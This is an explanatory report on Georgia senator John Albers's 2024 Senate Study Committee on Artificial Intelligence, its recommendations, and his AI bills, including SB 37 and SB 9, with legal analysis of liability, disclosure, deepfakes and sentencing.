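# John Albers, Georgia's Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence, and his AI bills

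## Who John Albers is and how the Senate committee on AI worked

John Albers is a Republican member of the Georgia State Senate from Roswell, a suburb north of Atlanta. In 2024 he chaired the Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which met over five months and made 22 recommendations for the state. A study committee is a temporary legislative committee that hears testimony and issues a report; it can recommend laws but not pass them. Albers has also sponsored AI-related bills, chiefly Senate Bill 9, on AI-generated material, and several bills on consumer data privacy.

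### Career and present office

Albers took office on January 10, 2011, and represents District 56, which covers parts of Cherokee, Cobb and north Fulton counties. *John Albers*, from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, lists him as vice chair of the Senate's science and technology committee in his first term and as chair of its Public Safety Committee from 2019 onward. He is also vice chair of the Finance Committee and sits on Appropriations, which handles the state budget.

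Albers has spent much of his career outside politics managing computer systems. BallotReady's *John Albers*, a candidate profile, lists him as chief information officer of the law firm Fisher Phillips from 2018 to 2021 and as managing partner of Sentry IT since then. He left the law firm after the Lincoln Project, a political group founded by Republicans opposed to Donald Trump, accused him of supporting legislation that would suppress voting. Albers called the accusation false. According to Ballotpedia, the firm said his work as a legislator was incompatible with his job there.

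On November 3, 2026, Albers won another two-year term with 52,410 votes (54 percent) to 44,704 for Democrat Patrick Thompson, whom he had also beaten in 2016 and 2022. In 2024 he won 61 percent of the vote.

In the same election, Democrats won all of Georgia's statewide constitutional offices and a majority in the state House, as Kallis reported in *Democrats look ahead after flipping state House and constitutional offices* (2026). Republicans kept the Senate by 29 seats to 27. But Josh McLaurin, a Democrat, will preside over it as lieutenant governor unless Republicans move to limit his powers, a possibility Bunch raised in *Incoming Georgia lieutenant governor Josh McLaurin faces Senate power struggle* (2026).

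### How a Georgia bill becomes law

A bill needs votes from a majority of all members in each chamber, or 29 of the 56 senators and 91 of the 180 representatives. Both chambers must pass the same text. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned.

Committees do much of the rewriting. They can replace a bill's text with a new version, called a committee substitute. The bill keeps its number even if the substitute deals with a different subject, so two votes on Senate Bill 9 a year apart may be votes on very different texts.

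Each legislature lasts two years. A bill that had not won final passage in 2025 could still be taken up in 2026, but if it had not done so by the end of the 2026 session, it died, and its sponsor would have to file it again as a new bill in 2027. If the Senate passes a bill in 2025 and the House passes a rewritten version in 2026, the bill still dies unless the two chambers agree on one text before the session ends.

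The 2026 election makes this path harder for Albers. From January 2027, his bills will have to pass a Democratic House, and a Democratic governor will have to accept them. In the Senate, Republicans have exactly the 29 votes needed to pass a bill.

### The committee's task and its members

A study committee needs none of these steps. The Senate created the AI committee on its own through Senate Resolution 476 during the 2024 session, which ran from January 8 to March 28. *AI Takes Centerstage in Georgia's Legislative Future*, a Georgia Tech news article from December 2024, says the committee was formed in May 2024, probably because the Senate's leaders named its members then.

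The resolution set four tasks, which the Georgia Senate's *Final Report of the Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists. The committee had to:

- work out policies for how state agencies develop, buy, use and keep assessing AI systems;
- review AI's likely effects on workers in the major industries;
- examine misuse and unintended consequences, particularly where no ethical standards protect people's dignity and autonomy;
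- look for ways to promote innovation and competition while enforcing existing consumer protection law and adding safeguards against fraud, bias, discrimination and invasions of privacy.

This is a very broad assignment for nine part-time members and a handful of staff. Only the first task concerns the government's own conduct, where a legislature can act most directly. The fourth combines promotion with restraint, and Albers described the committee's work in the same terms when it finished: "we must balance innovation with safeguards to protect privacy, fairness, and transparency."

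Six of the nine members were senators, four of them Republicans (Albers, Max Burns, Ed Setzler and Shawn Still) and two Democrats (Jason Esteves and Sheikh Rahman). The other three came from outside the legislature. Pascal Van Hentenryck directs Georgia Tech's AI hub and a federally funded research institute on AI and optimization. Robyn Crittenden was a managing director at the consulting firm Deloitte, and Frederic Miskawi was a vice president for AI at CGI, an IT services company.

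Half of the committee's senators (Albers, Burns and Rahman) will sit in the legislature that opens in January 2027. Esteves resigned in September 2025 to run for governor. Setzler lost his seat in November 2026 by 1,421 votes, and Still lost his by fewer than 5,000, as Forsyth County News' *Laura Murvartian will be first Democrat to represent part of Forsyth County* reports.

### Eight meetings

The committee met eight times between June 26 and December 3, 2024. All six senators attended every meeting, sometimes by video.

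| Date (2024) | Place | Subject | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | State Capitol, Atlanta | AI laws already in force | Senate policy office |
| July 17 | Georgia Tech, Atlanta | Higher education, effects on society | Georgia Tech, University of Georgia, Georgia College & State University |
| August 14 | Trilith Studios, Fayetteville | Entertainment, transportation | Trilith Studios, Filmbook Media and VIP Rights, state transportation department, "Smart Cities" |
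| September 12 | Georgia Cyber Center, Augusta | Cybersecurity, data privacy | TechNet, Booz Allen Hamilton, the Army at Fort Eisenhower, Heritage Foundation |
| October 2 | Online | Schools, AI abroad | Khan Academy, Future of Privacy Forum, state education department, CGI |
| October 23 | University of Georgia farm, Watkinsville | Agriculture, workforce | State agriculture department, University of Georgia, Georgia Association of Manufacturers, IBM |
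| November 8 | State Capitol | Healthcare, public safety | Emory Healthcare, Augusta University, Amazon Web Services, Mission Critical Partners, Deloitte |
| December 3 | State Capitol | Adoption of the report | No witnesses |

The first meeting was a staff briefing on state and federal rules and the European Union's AI Act, and the last was a vote on the report, leaving six meetings for outside witnesses. The vote to adopt the report was unanimous, according to the Georgia Senate's press release, *Sen. John Albers Announces Completion of Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eight of the nine members took part in that meeting; the attendance list omits Van Hentenryck. The report is 185 pages long, but the staff's account of the hearings and the recommendations fill only the first 20 or so. The rest is appendices of material from the witnesses.

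### What the witnesses told the committee

At Georgia Tech on July 17, Setzler asked whether AI in schools would discourage children from learning fundamentals such as math. Van Hentenryck suggested that teachers could use AI to show pupils how math is useful in the real world. Esteves thought it might be time to ask whether some basic parts of subjects like math are still necessary, since children could learn to do those tasks with the technology and spend the time on more complex concepts.

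The two senators' disagreement depends on a factual question, whether children need practice at routine calculation before they can grasp harder mathematics. If they do, dropping the routine work would leave them unready for the concepts Esteves wanted to make room for. Otherwise, Setzler's worry is much weaker. The staff's summary of the exchange contains no evidence either way.

Kristen DiCerbo, chief learning officer of Khan Academy, a nonprofit that runs an online learning service, addressed the question more directly in October. She testified that students learn more when they take an active part, work on material they can manage with a little support, get immediate feedback and see the value of what they are learning. She said AI tools have proven effective at providing all four. But Khan Academy makes such tools and demonstrated several at the hearing, and the summary cites no trial.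 Her principles also partly support Setzler, since a program that just gives pupils the answer takes away the practice they would get feedback on.

On November 8, Alistair Erskine, Emory Healthcare's chief information and digital officer, testified about AI systems already in use with patients. One is a conversational program that schedules appointments and gives general health guidance at any hour. Another, Abridge, listens to outpatient visits and speeds up the writing of medical notes. Emory had made it available to all its outpatient providers. A camera system monitors patients in their rooms and alerts staff when someone's position suggests a risk of falling out of bed. Emory had collected nearly 100 uses of generative AI, with more in development.

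The staff recorded Erskine as saying that these technologies do not collect personally identifiable information and that patients can opt out on admission. The first claim might be true of a camera that tracks only posture, but it is hard to reconcile with software that turns a conversation between a doctor and a named patient into an entry in that patient's record. An opt-out on admission would not help outpatients, because a hospital does not admit them. The Georgia Senate's report records no follow-up question about these safeguards and gives no figures for errors in the notes or for falls that the camera missed. It states that Emory's AI services improved nursing standards and helped predict serious health events, also without figures.

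On jobs, the committee heard mostly about a shortage of workers. The Georgia Association of Manufacturers reported 56 percent turnover in the state's manufacturing workforce in 2023 and said that a quarter of that workforce would become eligible to retire within several years. Its representatives described a Georgia employer that raised wages by 22 percent and improved benefits, still could not fill its jobs, and planned to move up to 7 percent of its production abroad. IBM then presented an estimate that 60 percent of workers would need some additional training by 2027 and described its free courses and apprenticeships. Automation is a remedy for a manufacturer that cannot hire, but the example is little evidence about clerks, call-center staff or illustrators, whose employers may be able to find workers but prefer not to hire them.

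Several companies also advised the committee on how to regulate them. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, wanted rules to vary with the level of risk and to place duties on developers or users according to their role. Miskawi, speaking for CGI, asked for safeguards that would not obstruct AI. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made the fullest case for new legislation, arguing for a data privacy law.

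### Who spoke and who did not

The report lists 30 speakers. Thirteen represented business, nine from companies and four from trade associations. Seven came from universities, including Emory's Erskine and a speaker from the University of Georgia's farm. Six spoke for government, if you count the Senate's own policy director and the "Smart Cities" speaker on local transportation. The other four came from nonprofits: two from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data privacy, and one each from Khan Academy and Heritage.

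All three outside members' employers are on the list. Van Hentenryck and Miskawi testified themselves, and Gabe Grab of Deloitte, Crittenden's firm, presented the frameworks that Deloitte uses to help clients prepare for AI and manage its risks. The committee went on to recommend that every state agency, school system, county and city write an AI plan, and consulting firms sell help with writing such plans. It is not improper for a study committee to draw on its members' expertise, though, and nothing suggests that these presentations decided the outcome.

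Several hearings had gaps in their witness lists. No union or employee spoke about the workforce. The entertainment session heard from a studio and an executive who handled intellectual property and name and likeness rights, but no actor, writer or visual effects artist. No classroom teacher, parent or student testified about schools, and no patient testified about healthcare. The public safety witnesses, a cloud provider and a consulting firm, described using past data to predict where emergencies will happen and using cameras to detect unusual events. No police officer, defense lawyer or civil liberties group was there to respond. The Georgia Technology Authority, which oversees much of the state government's computing, did not testify about AI in state agencies, even though that was the first task in the resolution.

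The committee did hear about some risks. Nicholas Creel of Georgia College & State University discussed bias and discrimination, and John Chiaramonte of Mission Critical Partners, a public safety consultancy, warned against unchecked automation. However, the summaries don't mention whether advanced AI could help people build weapons or escape its developers' control. The closest testimony came from Steven Rehn, an Army technology official, who described AI as a technology that can take lives in battle. State legislatures were considering such risks. During the same months, California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. Georgia's committee called no researcher on these risks and nobody from a company known mainly for building such models.

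The gap in the committee's witness list that matters most for Albers's later work concerns deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that AI has made or altered so that they seem to show something real. The committee recommended severe criminal penalties for deceptive deepfakes, but the list includes no prosecutor, election official, free speech lawyer or deepfake victim.

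## What the committee recommended and what followed

The committee's 22 recommendations fill about four pages of its report and vary in detail. The one on AI plans for government has ten headings, while the one on legal liability for AI products is two sentences long. Williams reported in *Georgia state senators work on real world guardrails* (2024) that, according to Albers, the report did not yet call for any specific bill but bills would follow.

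| Effect | Recommendations, with their numbers in the report |
|---|---|
| Bind public bodies | AI plans for every agency, school system, county and city (1); advice on which AI tools to use (5); reports on tools in use and the return on them (6); plans for schools (9) and for the state's universities and technical colleges (10) |
| Bind companies | New laws on privacy, deepfakes and disclosure (2); transparency about AI in products and services (14); disclosure whenever a person deals with an AI (16); severe penalties for deceptive deepfakes (17); the same liability as for physical products (18) |
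| Fund or encourage | AI courses in schools (7); retraining (8); AI in emergency response (11), healthcare (12) and mental health (13); voluntary transparency certificates (15); human oversight (19); film incentives (20); farm grants (21); research partnerships (22) |
| Prepare later laws | A statewide definition of AI (3); a state AI board, another year for the study committee and work with other states (4) |

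Ten of the 22 recommendations would only fund or encourage something, and the committee did not estimate what any of them would cost. The farm grants have a fairly clear basis. Tyler Harper, the state's agriculture commissioner, had told the committee that family farms usually pass up new technology because of its cost. The film incentives are harder to judge. The committee wanted to reward projects that use AI so that productions would stay in Georgia, but AI could also reduce the number of people those productions employ there.

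### A definition of AI

Under the proposed definition, an AI system emulates a person's ability to take in information and uses that information "to emulate a human cognitive process". These processes include but are not limited to learning, reasoning, planning, predicting, acting and communicating.

A chatbot clearly qualifies, since it takes in text and communicates. So does a spam filter, which reads messages and predicts which ones are junk. Spreadsheet formulas are harder to classify. People add up columns of numbers in their heads, but most readers would call that calculation rather than AI. A forecasting formula, which fits a line to past sales and extends it to next month, makes a prediction, so it is AI on a literal reading.

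The Georgia Technology Authority's *Generative AI Responsible Use (SS-25-001)* (2025), a standard for state agencies, instead defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition does not require anyone to decide whether software emulates thought, but it probably covers the forecasting formula too.

This breadth matters more for some duties than for others. If a city must write a general plan for its use of AI, it makes little difference whether its spam filter counts. But a company that sells accounting software would need to know whether one forecasting formula makes its spreadsheet an "AI product", because the committee wanted to attach liability to that term.

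### AI plans for every public body

The planning requirement would cover 538 cities, 159 counties and 181 school systems, by Williams's count, as well as every state agency. Each would have to set goals, name the people responsible (including an AI ethics board or committee), guard against bias and decide when a person should step in. It would also need to train its staff and have a procedure for reporting malfunctions.

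The case for such plans is strongest when a government uses AI to make decisions about residents, such as whether to stop someone's benefits. The resident can't switch to another provider, and a plan would at least make the agency decide in advance who is responsible for mistakes.

However, the same ten headings would apply to a town with five employees that uses AI only to draft an occasional letter. The committee set no minimum size, deadline or budget. Parts of its list look like a template for a large company. For example, the laws that a plan might have to address include the European Union's data protection regulation and California's consumer privacy act, neither of which normally applies to a Georgia county. A small town would probably copy a model plan, and residents would learn little from it about how the town uses AI. They would learn more from the reports on AI tools in use that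 the committee proposed separately, and those reports would take less work to produce.

### Disclosure

The committee wanted companies to disclose how they use AI in products and services, especially where it affects people's freedom, finances or health. It also wanted "a full disclosure" in any interaction between a person and an AI interface.

A bank might use a chatbot to answer customers' questions and a scoring system to help decide who gets a loan. The rule on interactions covers the chatbot, and one line at the top of the chat might satisfy it, although the committee did not define "full". A loan applicant has far more at stake but may never interact with the scoring system. Only the general transparency rule would help her, and it could mean anything from a sentence in the terms and conditions to an explanation of why the bank turned her down.

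Disclosure takes little effort, and a customer who knows she is talking to software can check its answers elsewhere. But if every map app and autocorrect tool carries a notice, people will stop reading the notices. The committee also proposed voluntary certificates for companies committed to transparency. These would make sense only if companies had to do more to earn one than follow the compulsory rules.

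In 2026 the legislature passed a narrower measure, Senate Bill 540. According to lawyers at Baker Donelson, writing in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the bill requires chatbot operators to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, use reasonable methods to verify age, and have a procedure for responding when users mention suicide or self-harm. It also bars operators from offering rewards to increase engagement. Ungovr, an online list of laws, gives the effective date as July 1, 2027. The lawyers credit the 2024 committee with shaping the legislature's approach to AI, but they do not trace this bill to the committee's disclosure proposals.

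### Liability for harm

The liability proposal would give people injured by an AI product the same protections as people injured by a physical product. Product liability law lets people harmed by a defective product recover damages from its maker or seller, often without proving that anyone was careless.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether she can take two medicines together, the chatbot wrongly says yes, and she ends up in the hospital.

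She has to work out who made the product. An AI company trained the model, a software firm adapted it to answer health questions, and the pharmacy put its own name on the chatbot. The same problem arises with physical goods, where the law broadly holds the maker of a faulty part responsible for the part and the assembler responsible for the finished product. With a chatbot, it may be very hard to tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the software firm's instructions to it. Georgia law also treats manufacturers more strictly than businesses that only sell a product, so the pharmacy would say it had just passed the chatbot on.

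She then has to show a defect. A single wrong answer may not be enough, because even a very reliable chatbot will sometimes make mistakes. She could argue that the design was bad, for instance because the chatbot did not check a database of drug interactions or send her to a pharmacist. The companies would reply that a chatbot that avoids such questions also withholds good advice from many other people. She could instead argue that the companies failed to warn her, but a "not medical advice" notice might defeat that claim.

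A court might also find that software is not a product. Georgia's statute on manufacturers covers personal property sold as new, a description that fits physical goods better than a free website. The committee's proposal would presumably remove that obstacle, but it might not be enough for this customer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell gravely ill after eating mushrooms they had picked using a published guide. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the guide's contents, even though the book was a physical object. If a Georgia court treated the chatbot like a printed book of medical advice, the customer could lose. A bill to protect her would have to state that a chatbot's answers are part of the product.

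I think the principle is sound where software does a physical job. A driver whose brakes fail should not have a weaker claim because the fault was in the code, and the carmaker is the one who can prevent the next accident. The principle is much less clearly sound for advice, since a developer cannot test every question people might ask, and a small company might leave the market before finding out what it owed. A New York State Senate committee voted for a narrower bill, which the Senate's *Meeting Agenda* describes as imposing liability for damages caused by a chatbot "impersonating certain licensed professionals". Under that bill, the pharmacy's customer would have to show that the chatbot had posed as a pharmacist or doctor.

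According to Chambers, Georgia legislators introduced at least one bill on AI and product liability in the 2025–26 session, but neither of the two main AI bills it lists as passed deals with the subject.

### Human oversight

The committee wanted the state to encourage two kinds of human oversight of AI, particularly in healthcare, public safety and finance. One is a "human in the loop," who must approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect, and the other is a "human on the loop," who watches the system and can step in.

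The committee recommended both human approval of AI decisions and human monitoring of them, without saying when to use each. A doctor can approve an AI-written note before it enters a patient's record. But a bank that blocks suspicious card payments within a second can't wait for approval, so a person can only monitor the pattern of blocked payments and correct errors later. Approval also does little good if the reviewer must review hundreds of decisions an hour and accepts nearly all of them.

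Senate Bill 444, which the legislature passed in 2026, deals with that weakness better. It bars health insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI. A qualified clinician must take part in the decision, and the AI may not override the clinician's judgment. The bill sets a compulsory rule for one kind of decision, while the committee had only proposed encouragement. The lawyers do not link the bill to the committee's proposal. In May 2026, Chambers still listed the bill as awaiting Governor Brian Kemp's decision.

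### Strict rules and the wish not to stifle innovation

Albers said the state needed laws "to support AI regulation without stifling innovation", according to The Center Square's *Committee on AI unanimously approves recommendations, encourages use*. Setzler went further, saying at the committee's last meeting that "we're not approaching this with a regulatory mindset". Yet he and his colleagues voted for disclosure in any interaction with an AI, liability for any AI product and severe criminal penalties for deceptive deepfakes.

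There is a reasonable case for combining disclosure with liability. None of the 22 recommendations would require a company to get a license or pass a test before releasing an AI system. Disclosure leaves developers free to build what they like, and liability costs them money only when someone is hurt. People may also adopt AI more readily if they know when they are using it and can recover damages if it injures them.

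A small developer could answer that uncertainty is also a burden. It would not know what "full disclosure" requires or whether it counts as the maker of a chatbot that another company has adapted, and it can afford fewer lawyers than Google. TechNet, a technology trade group, had also urged the committee to make privacy and cybersecurity rules compatible with those elsewhere.

The committee's recommendations apply to "any AI system" and "any AI product", which is hard to reconcile with the view of lawyers at Baker Donelson that it called for "targeted interventions" and avoided sweeping regulation. Most of the conflict comes from the recommendations' wording, and a careful bill could resolve that part by limiting disclosure to conversations and important decisions, and liability to physical injury. The committee left those choices for later, which probably made a unanimous vote easier.

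### What the recommendations leave out

The recommendations don't distinguish the most capable AI models from ordinary software. They don't call for tests of dangerous abilities, and neither they nor the summaries of the hearings mention weapons or loss of control. Human oversight provides some protection against ordinary errors, but it depends on people still being able to override the system. Albers mentioned *The Terminator* at the final meeting and called the fear behind such films healthy, but the guardrails he and his colleagues proposed were for other problems.

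A state willing to impose liability on every AI product sold there could also ask the largest developers to publish their safety tests. The committee could at least have explained why it did not recommend this. One can argue that these dangers are a matter for the federal government, which has the intelligence agencies and can negotiate with other countries. In September 2026 Jon Ossoff, a Democratic US senator from Georgia, asked the president and Congress for inspectors in leading AI labs, defenses against bioterrorism and an international treaty, as Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Jon Ossoff calls for inspectors at AI research labs amid industry fears* (2026).

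The recommendations also omit discrimination by private companies, although the Senate had asked the committee to examine safeguards against it. Bias appears only in the plans for public bodies. Senate Bill 167 of 2025 would have required private companies that use certain AI systems to guard against discrimination, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, but it did not become law.

### The AI board bill

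Albers filed Senate Bill 37, the AI Accountability Act, in January 2025 to carry out several of the recommendations. Fellow committee members Burns, Esteves and Still were among the cosponsors. *Senate Bill 37* repeats the committee's definition of AI word for word. It would have required every state agency, county, city and school system to publish an AI plan by December 31, 2026, but set no penalty for failing to do so. Its list of required contents for the plans was shorter than the committee's and left out the demand that people be able to understand AI decisions.

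It would also have created a Georgia Board for Artificial Intelligence with 12 unpaid members. The governor, the president of the Senate and the speaker of the House would each have appointed four. The board would have published model plans and made recommendations once a year, with no power to approve or forbid anything.

On February 26, 2025, the Senate Economic Development and Tourism Committee heard the bill but did not vote on it. According to the Georgia Recorder (2025), Brandon Beach, the Republican chair, said Congressman Rich McCormick had called to ask the senators to leave AI to the federal government. Beach said the call would not decide the matter, but he shared the concern about each state setting its own AI policy. Albers replied that McCormick was mistaken because the bill dealt only with state and local government, and Senator Josh McLaurin, a Democrat, agreed. I think they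 were right, since Congress was unlikely to write AI plans for Georgia's counties.

Frank Ginn, another Republican, had a better objection. The Senate had just passed a bill to cut red tape, and he could not see what an AI board would decide. Albers said that the board would advise and that its members would be AI experts. But the bill asked only for people "of recognized ability and achievement", so a governor could have appointed four people with no AI expertise. The state's technology authority could also have written the model plans without a new board.

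The Georgia Municipal Association's *SB 37 "AI Accountability Act"* lists the association as neutral, so the cities that would have had to write the plans were not organizing against the bill. Beach promised another hearing, but BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, records no action after the February hearing. The bill died on April 2, 2026.

### Later study committees

The 2024 committee had asked to continue its work in 2025. Albers introduced a resolution for a successor, as Now Habersham's *Medical cannabis access, ‘fair’ tax policies and more on deck* reports, and the Senate adopted it on April 2, 2025. The Georgia Senate's *SR 391* added digital currency to the committee's subject and gave it until December 1. Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones had to choose the six members, but the Georgia Senate's *2025 Special and Study Committees* (2025) marks the committee "Not Appointed".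 Eleven of the 18 other Senate study committees on the list have the same label, so the lack of appointments is weak evidence of hostility to Albers or to AI legislation.

Jones appointed a committee on children, social media and AI. Albers was not a member, but Setzler and Rahman were, and Still co-chaired it with Sally Harrell, a Democrat. The committee held a hearing on the harms of AI chatbots in October 2025 and adopted its report unanimously on December 10, according to the Georgia Senate Press Office's *Senate Study Committee on the Impact of Social Media and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

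In 2026 the Senate created a third committee, on AI in the creative industries. The Georgia Senate's *Senate Resolution 789* cites fears among filmmakers and writers that AI will replace human artists, a concern missing from the 2024 proposal for film incentives. Chambers describes the new committee, which was to end on December 1, 2026, as building on Albers's. In June, the Office of Lt. Governor Burt Jones (2026) announced appointments to three other study committees but not to this one.

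### Rules for state agencies

State agencies already had rules on AI when the committee met. The Georgia Technology Authority's general policy and standard carry 2023 numbers, and agencies must get the authority's approval before they buy or deploy AI tools. The generative AI standard, which took effect on July 1, 2025, added more detailed duties:

- A qualified employee, meaning one who would otherwise have been responsible for the content, must review anything AI generates before official use.
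- A label must name the tool, summarize the task and identify the reviewer.
- Staff may not enter personal or health information without the authority's approval.
- Agencies must keep an inventory of their generative AI systems, audit them every year and report significant incidents within 48 hours.

These rules overlap with much of what the committee wanted from public bodies, and the rule on labels is far clearer than "full disclosure". But the Georgia Technology Authority's *Red Light, Green Light* (2025) credits the framework to the authority and its AI Advisory Council and does not mention the Senate report. The Technical College System of Georgia's *Artificial Intelligence Responsible Use* (2025) records that the system adopted a procedure on responsible AI use in October 2025. The committee had recommended AI plans for those colleges, but the timing alone does not show that its report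 prompted the procedure.

The standard also covers much less of government than the committee had in mind. It exempts the courts, the legislature, the University System and departments run by elected officials, such as the Department of Agriculture. It does not apply to cities, counties or school systems, so a city clerk is not bound by its rule that state employees label policy briefs they draft with ChatGPT.

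House Bill 147 would have narrowed that gap. It called for a yearly inventory of state agencies' AI systems and similar reports from local governments by the end of 2027, according to Recording Law's *Georgia AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). The Georgia Technology Authority's *Georgia AI Advisory Council* (2025) reports that the House passed the bill 172–0 in February 2025, but the Senate sent it back to committee that March. It was still pending in early 2026, and Chambers does not list it among the bills passed that year.

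## Senate Bill 9 on AI-generated obscene material and election deepfakes

Albers filed Senate Bill 9 on January 14, 2025, six weeks after his study committee recommended severe penalties for deceptive deepfakes. The Senate passed the bill 46–9 on March 4. Its version dealt with AI-generated sexual images of children and longer sentences for criminals who use AI. The House replaced both parts with rules on deepfakes in election campaigns and passed its version 152–12 on March 27. The chambers never agreed on one text, and the bill died in 2026.

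### What each version would have done

As Albers introduced it, *Senate Bill 9* would have made it a felony to "knowingly distribute, solicit, or possess with intent to distribute" obscene, realistic-looking AI-generated images that appeared to show a child under 16 in sexually explicit conduct. The ban would have applied even if the child did not exist, with a penalty of one to 15 years in prison.

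The bill also contained a sentence enhancement, which would have raised the penalty for any of a long list of crimes if the offender "knowingly and intentionally used an artificial intelligence system" to commit it. The judge would have had to impose six to 12 months of confinement for a misdemeanor, and a minimum of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine for a felony.

The version of Senate Bill 9 that the Senate passed kept both parts. It extended the bill to cover images of a child alone, which the first draft had arguably missed. If a felony already carried a minimum of two years or more, using AI would add another year. The Senate also dropped a proposed second stage of the trial, in which jurors would have considered the use of AI only after finding the defendant guilty.

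On March 20, according to Open States' *SB 9*, the House technology committee approved a substitute that dealt only with elections. The House Rules Committee then revised it. The final version, the Georgia General Assembly's *substitute to SB 9*, would make it a crime if someone in a campaign "publishes, broadcasts, streams, or uploads materially deceptive media within 90 days of an election". The person would have to know the material was false and intend to deceive voters, either to affect the result or to cause confusion about how the election is run. A first offense would be a misdemeanor. A repeat offense would carry two to five years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

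Brad Thomas, the Republican who handled the bill in the House, had proposed much the same thing the year before in House Bill 986. That bill would have made distributing election deepfakes a felony, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia House backs ban on election deepfakes*. The House passed it in February 2024 and the Senate tabled it in March, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. Senate Bill 9 gave Thomas another way to get the proposal to the Senate. Tong (2025) wrote in *Georgia House advances bill targeting deceptive AI in political campaigns* that some of the bill's cosponsors told reporters nobody had informed them of the change.

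| Case | Senate version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI image of a child who does not exist | A crime to distribute or solicit it, if it is obscene | No effect |
| Sexual deepfake of a real adult | Outside the new crime, but a longer sentence if sharing it already breaks Georgia law | A crime only if campaign staff use it to deceive voters within 90 days of an election |
| Labeled satire of a candidate | No effect | Legal, if the label meets the rules |
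| Fraud in which AI only drafted the emails | A longer sentence | No effect |

### Images of children who do not exist

Georgia law was unclear on whether AI-generated sexual material is illegal when the people in it only appear to be children, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Albers wanted to settle the question, but the US Supreme Court had limited how he could do so.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of real children even if the images are not obscene, because making them involves abusing a child. Congress later banned images that merely appear to show minors, including computer-generated ones. The Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Nobody abuses a child to make a wholly artificial image, so the reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply. The ban could also have covered a serious film in which an adult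 actor plays a teenager.

Obscene material has no such protection, whoever appears in it. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it meets three conditions:

- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
- It shows sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

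Albers's bill followed this test closely. A realistic image of an invented young child in a sexual act would almost certainly meet it, while a scene from a serious film about abuse would not. This makes the crime in the Senate bill much easier to defend in court than the ban in *Ashcroft*. But prosecutors would have to prove obscenity to a jury each time, which they don't have to do when the child is real.

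The bill also did not punish people who only keep such images. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for having obscene material at home. A federal judge in Wisconsin applied that ruling to AI-generated images of children in *United States v. Anderegg* (2025). He dismissed a possession charge but allowed charges of producing and distributing the images to proceed.

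The Senate's text repealed Georgia's existing section on distributing obscene material and put the AI crime in its place, which was harder to defend. A federal appeals court had already ruled against the old section's ban on advertising, so prosecutors may not have been able to rely on it. Still, the bill was meant to close a gap, and it could have done so without removing a broader prohibition.

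### Sexual deepfakes of real people

*Ashcroft* left open what the law may do about fake sexual images of real children. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told the Journal-Constitution that this was the next question for federal law. Since *Ashcroft*, several federal appeals courts have upheld convictions over sexual images that put a real child's face on another person's body, because such images harm an identifiable child.

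In January 2025, before either chamber had voted on the bill, police arrested a vendor who serviced a high school in Gilmer County, Georgia, accusing him of photographing female students and using AI to turn the pictures into pornography. The police therefore evidently had some existing law to use when the victims were real. Tong reported that the parents of eight victims, aged 12 to 17, later sued the vendor and Pepsi. The new crime in the Senate's bill would not have helped the oldest of the victims, because it covered only images of children who appeared to be under 16.

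The new crime also did not protect adults, but Georgia already had a law against harassing adults by sharing sexual images of them, including fake ones. That law is in a chapter of the criminal code covered by the sentencing enhancement in the Senate's version, so someone who used AI to make a sexual deepfake of a former partner and posted it could have faced a longer sentence.

In 2026 the Senate passed a more direct measure, the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 398*. It would have made generating an obscene AI image of a real adult without their consent punishable by one to ten years in prison, even if nobody else saw the image. For an image of a minor, the usual range was five to 20 years. The ACLU of Georgia (2026) opposed an earlier draft because its sections on images that were not obscene could have covered satire and political commentary. The group became neutral after legislators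 removed those sections. The bill did not become law that session, according to the Georgia First Amendment Foundation's *Legislative Watch 2026* (2026).

### Longer sentences for using AI

Albers said the enhancement was necessary because AI had become such a powerful tool. According to Capitol Beat, he said the aim was deterrence, not just punishment.

Suppose two people each steal $100 by emailing strangers to sell concert tickets that do not exist. One writes her own email, and the other asks a chatbot to draft his. Under the Senate's text, a person uses AI by being the "proximate cause" of an AI system "receiving an input or providing an output", so his one request is enough. He would face at least six months of confinement, although he stole no more than she did. For a theft of $25,000 or more, using the chatbot would raise the minimum from two years to three.

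Punishing some uses of AI more severely makes sense, because a cloned voice can convince a grandmother that her grandson needs bail money, and a program can deceive thousands of people at once. Legislatures similarly raise sentences for crimes committed with guns, because a gun makes a robbery more likely to end in a death. But a chatbot that fixes the grammar in a fraudulent email does not make the fraud much more dangerous. When AI helps a thief steal more, Georgia's theft law already provides longer sentences for larger amounts.

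Deterrence is a weak argument for the enhancement as Albers wrote it. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research and found that the chance of getting caught deters crime much more than the length of the sentence does. The enhancement would not help the police catch anyone. A fraudster who knew about it could also avoid it by writing his own emails and still commit the fraud.

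The list of crimes does not match the danger from AI either. It includes theft, fraud and every offense in the chapter on public order, but not burglary or robbery, so a burglar who used AI to find empty houses would get no extra time. The list does include the chapter containing the bill's own image crime, so someone who generated an obscene image and then distributed it could face a minimum of two years rather than the one year stated for that crime.

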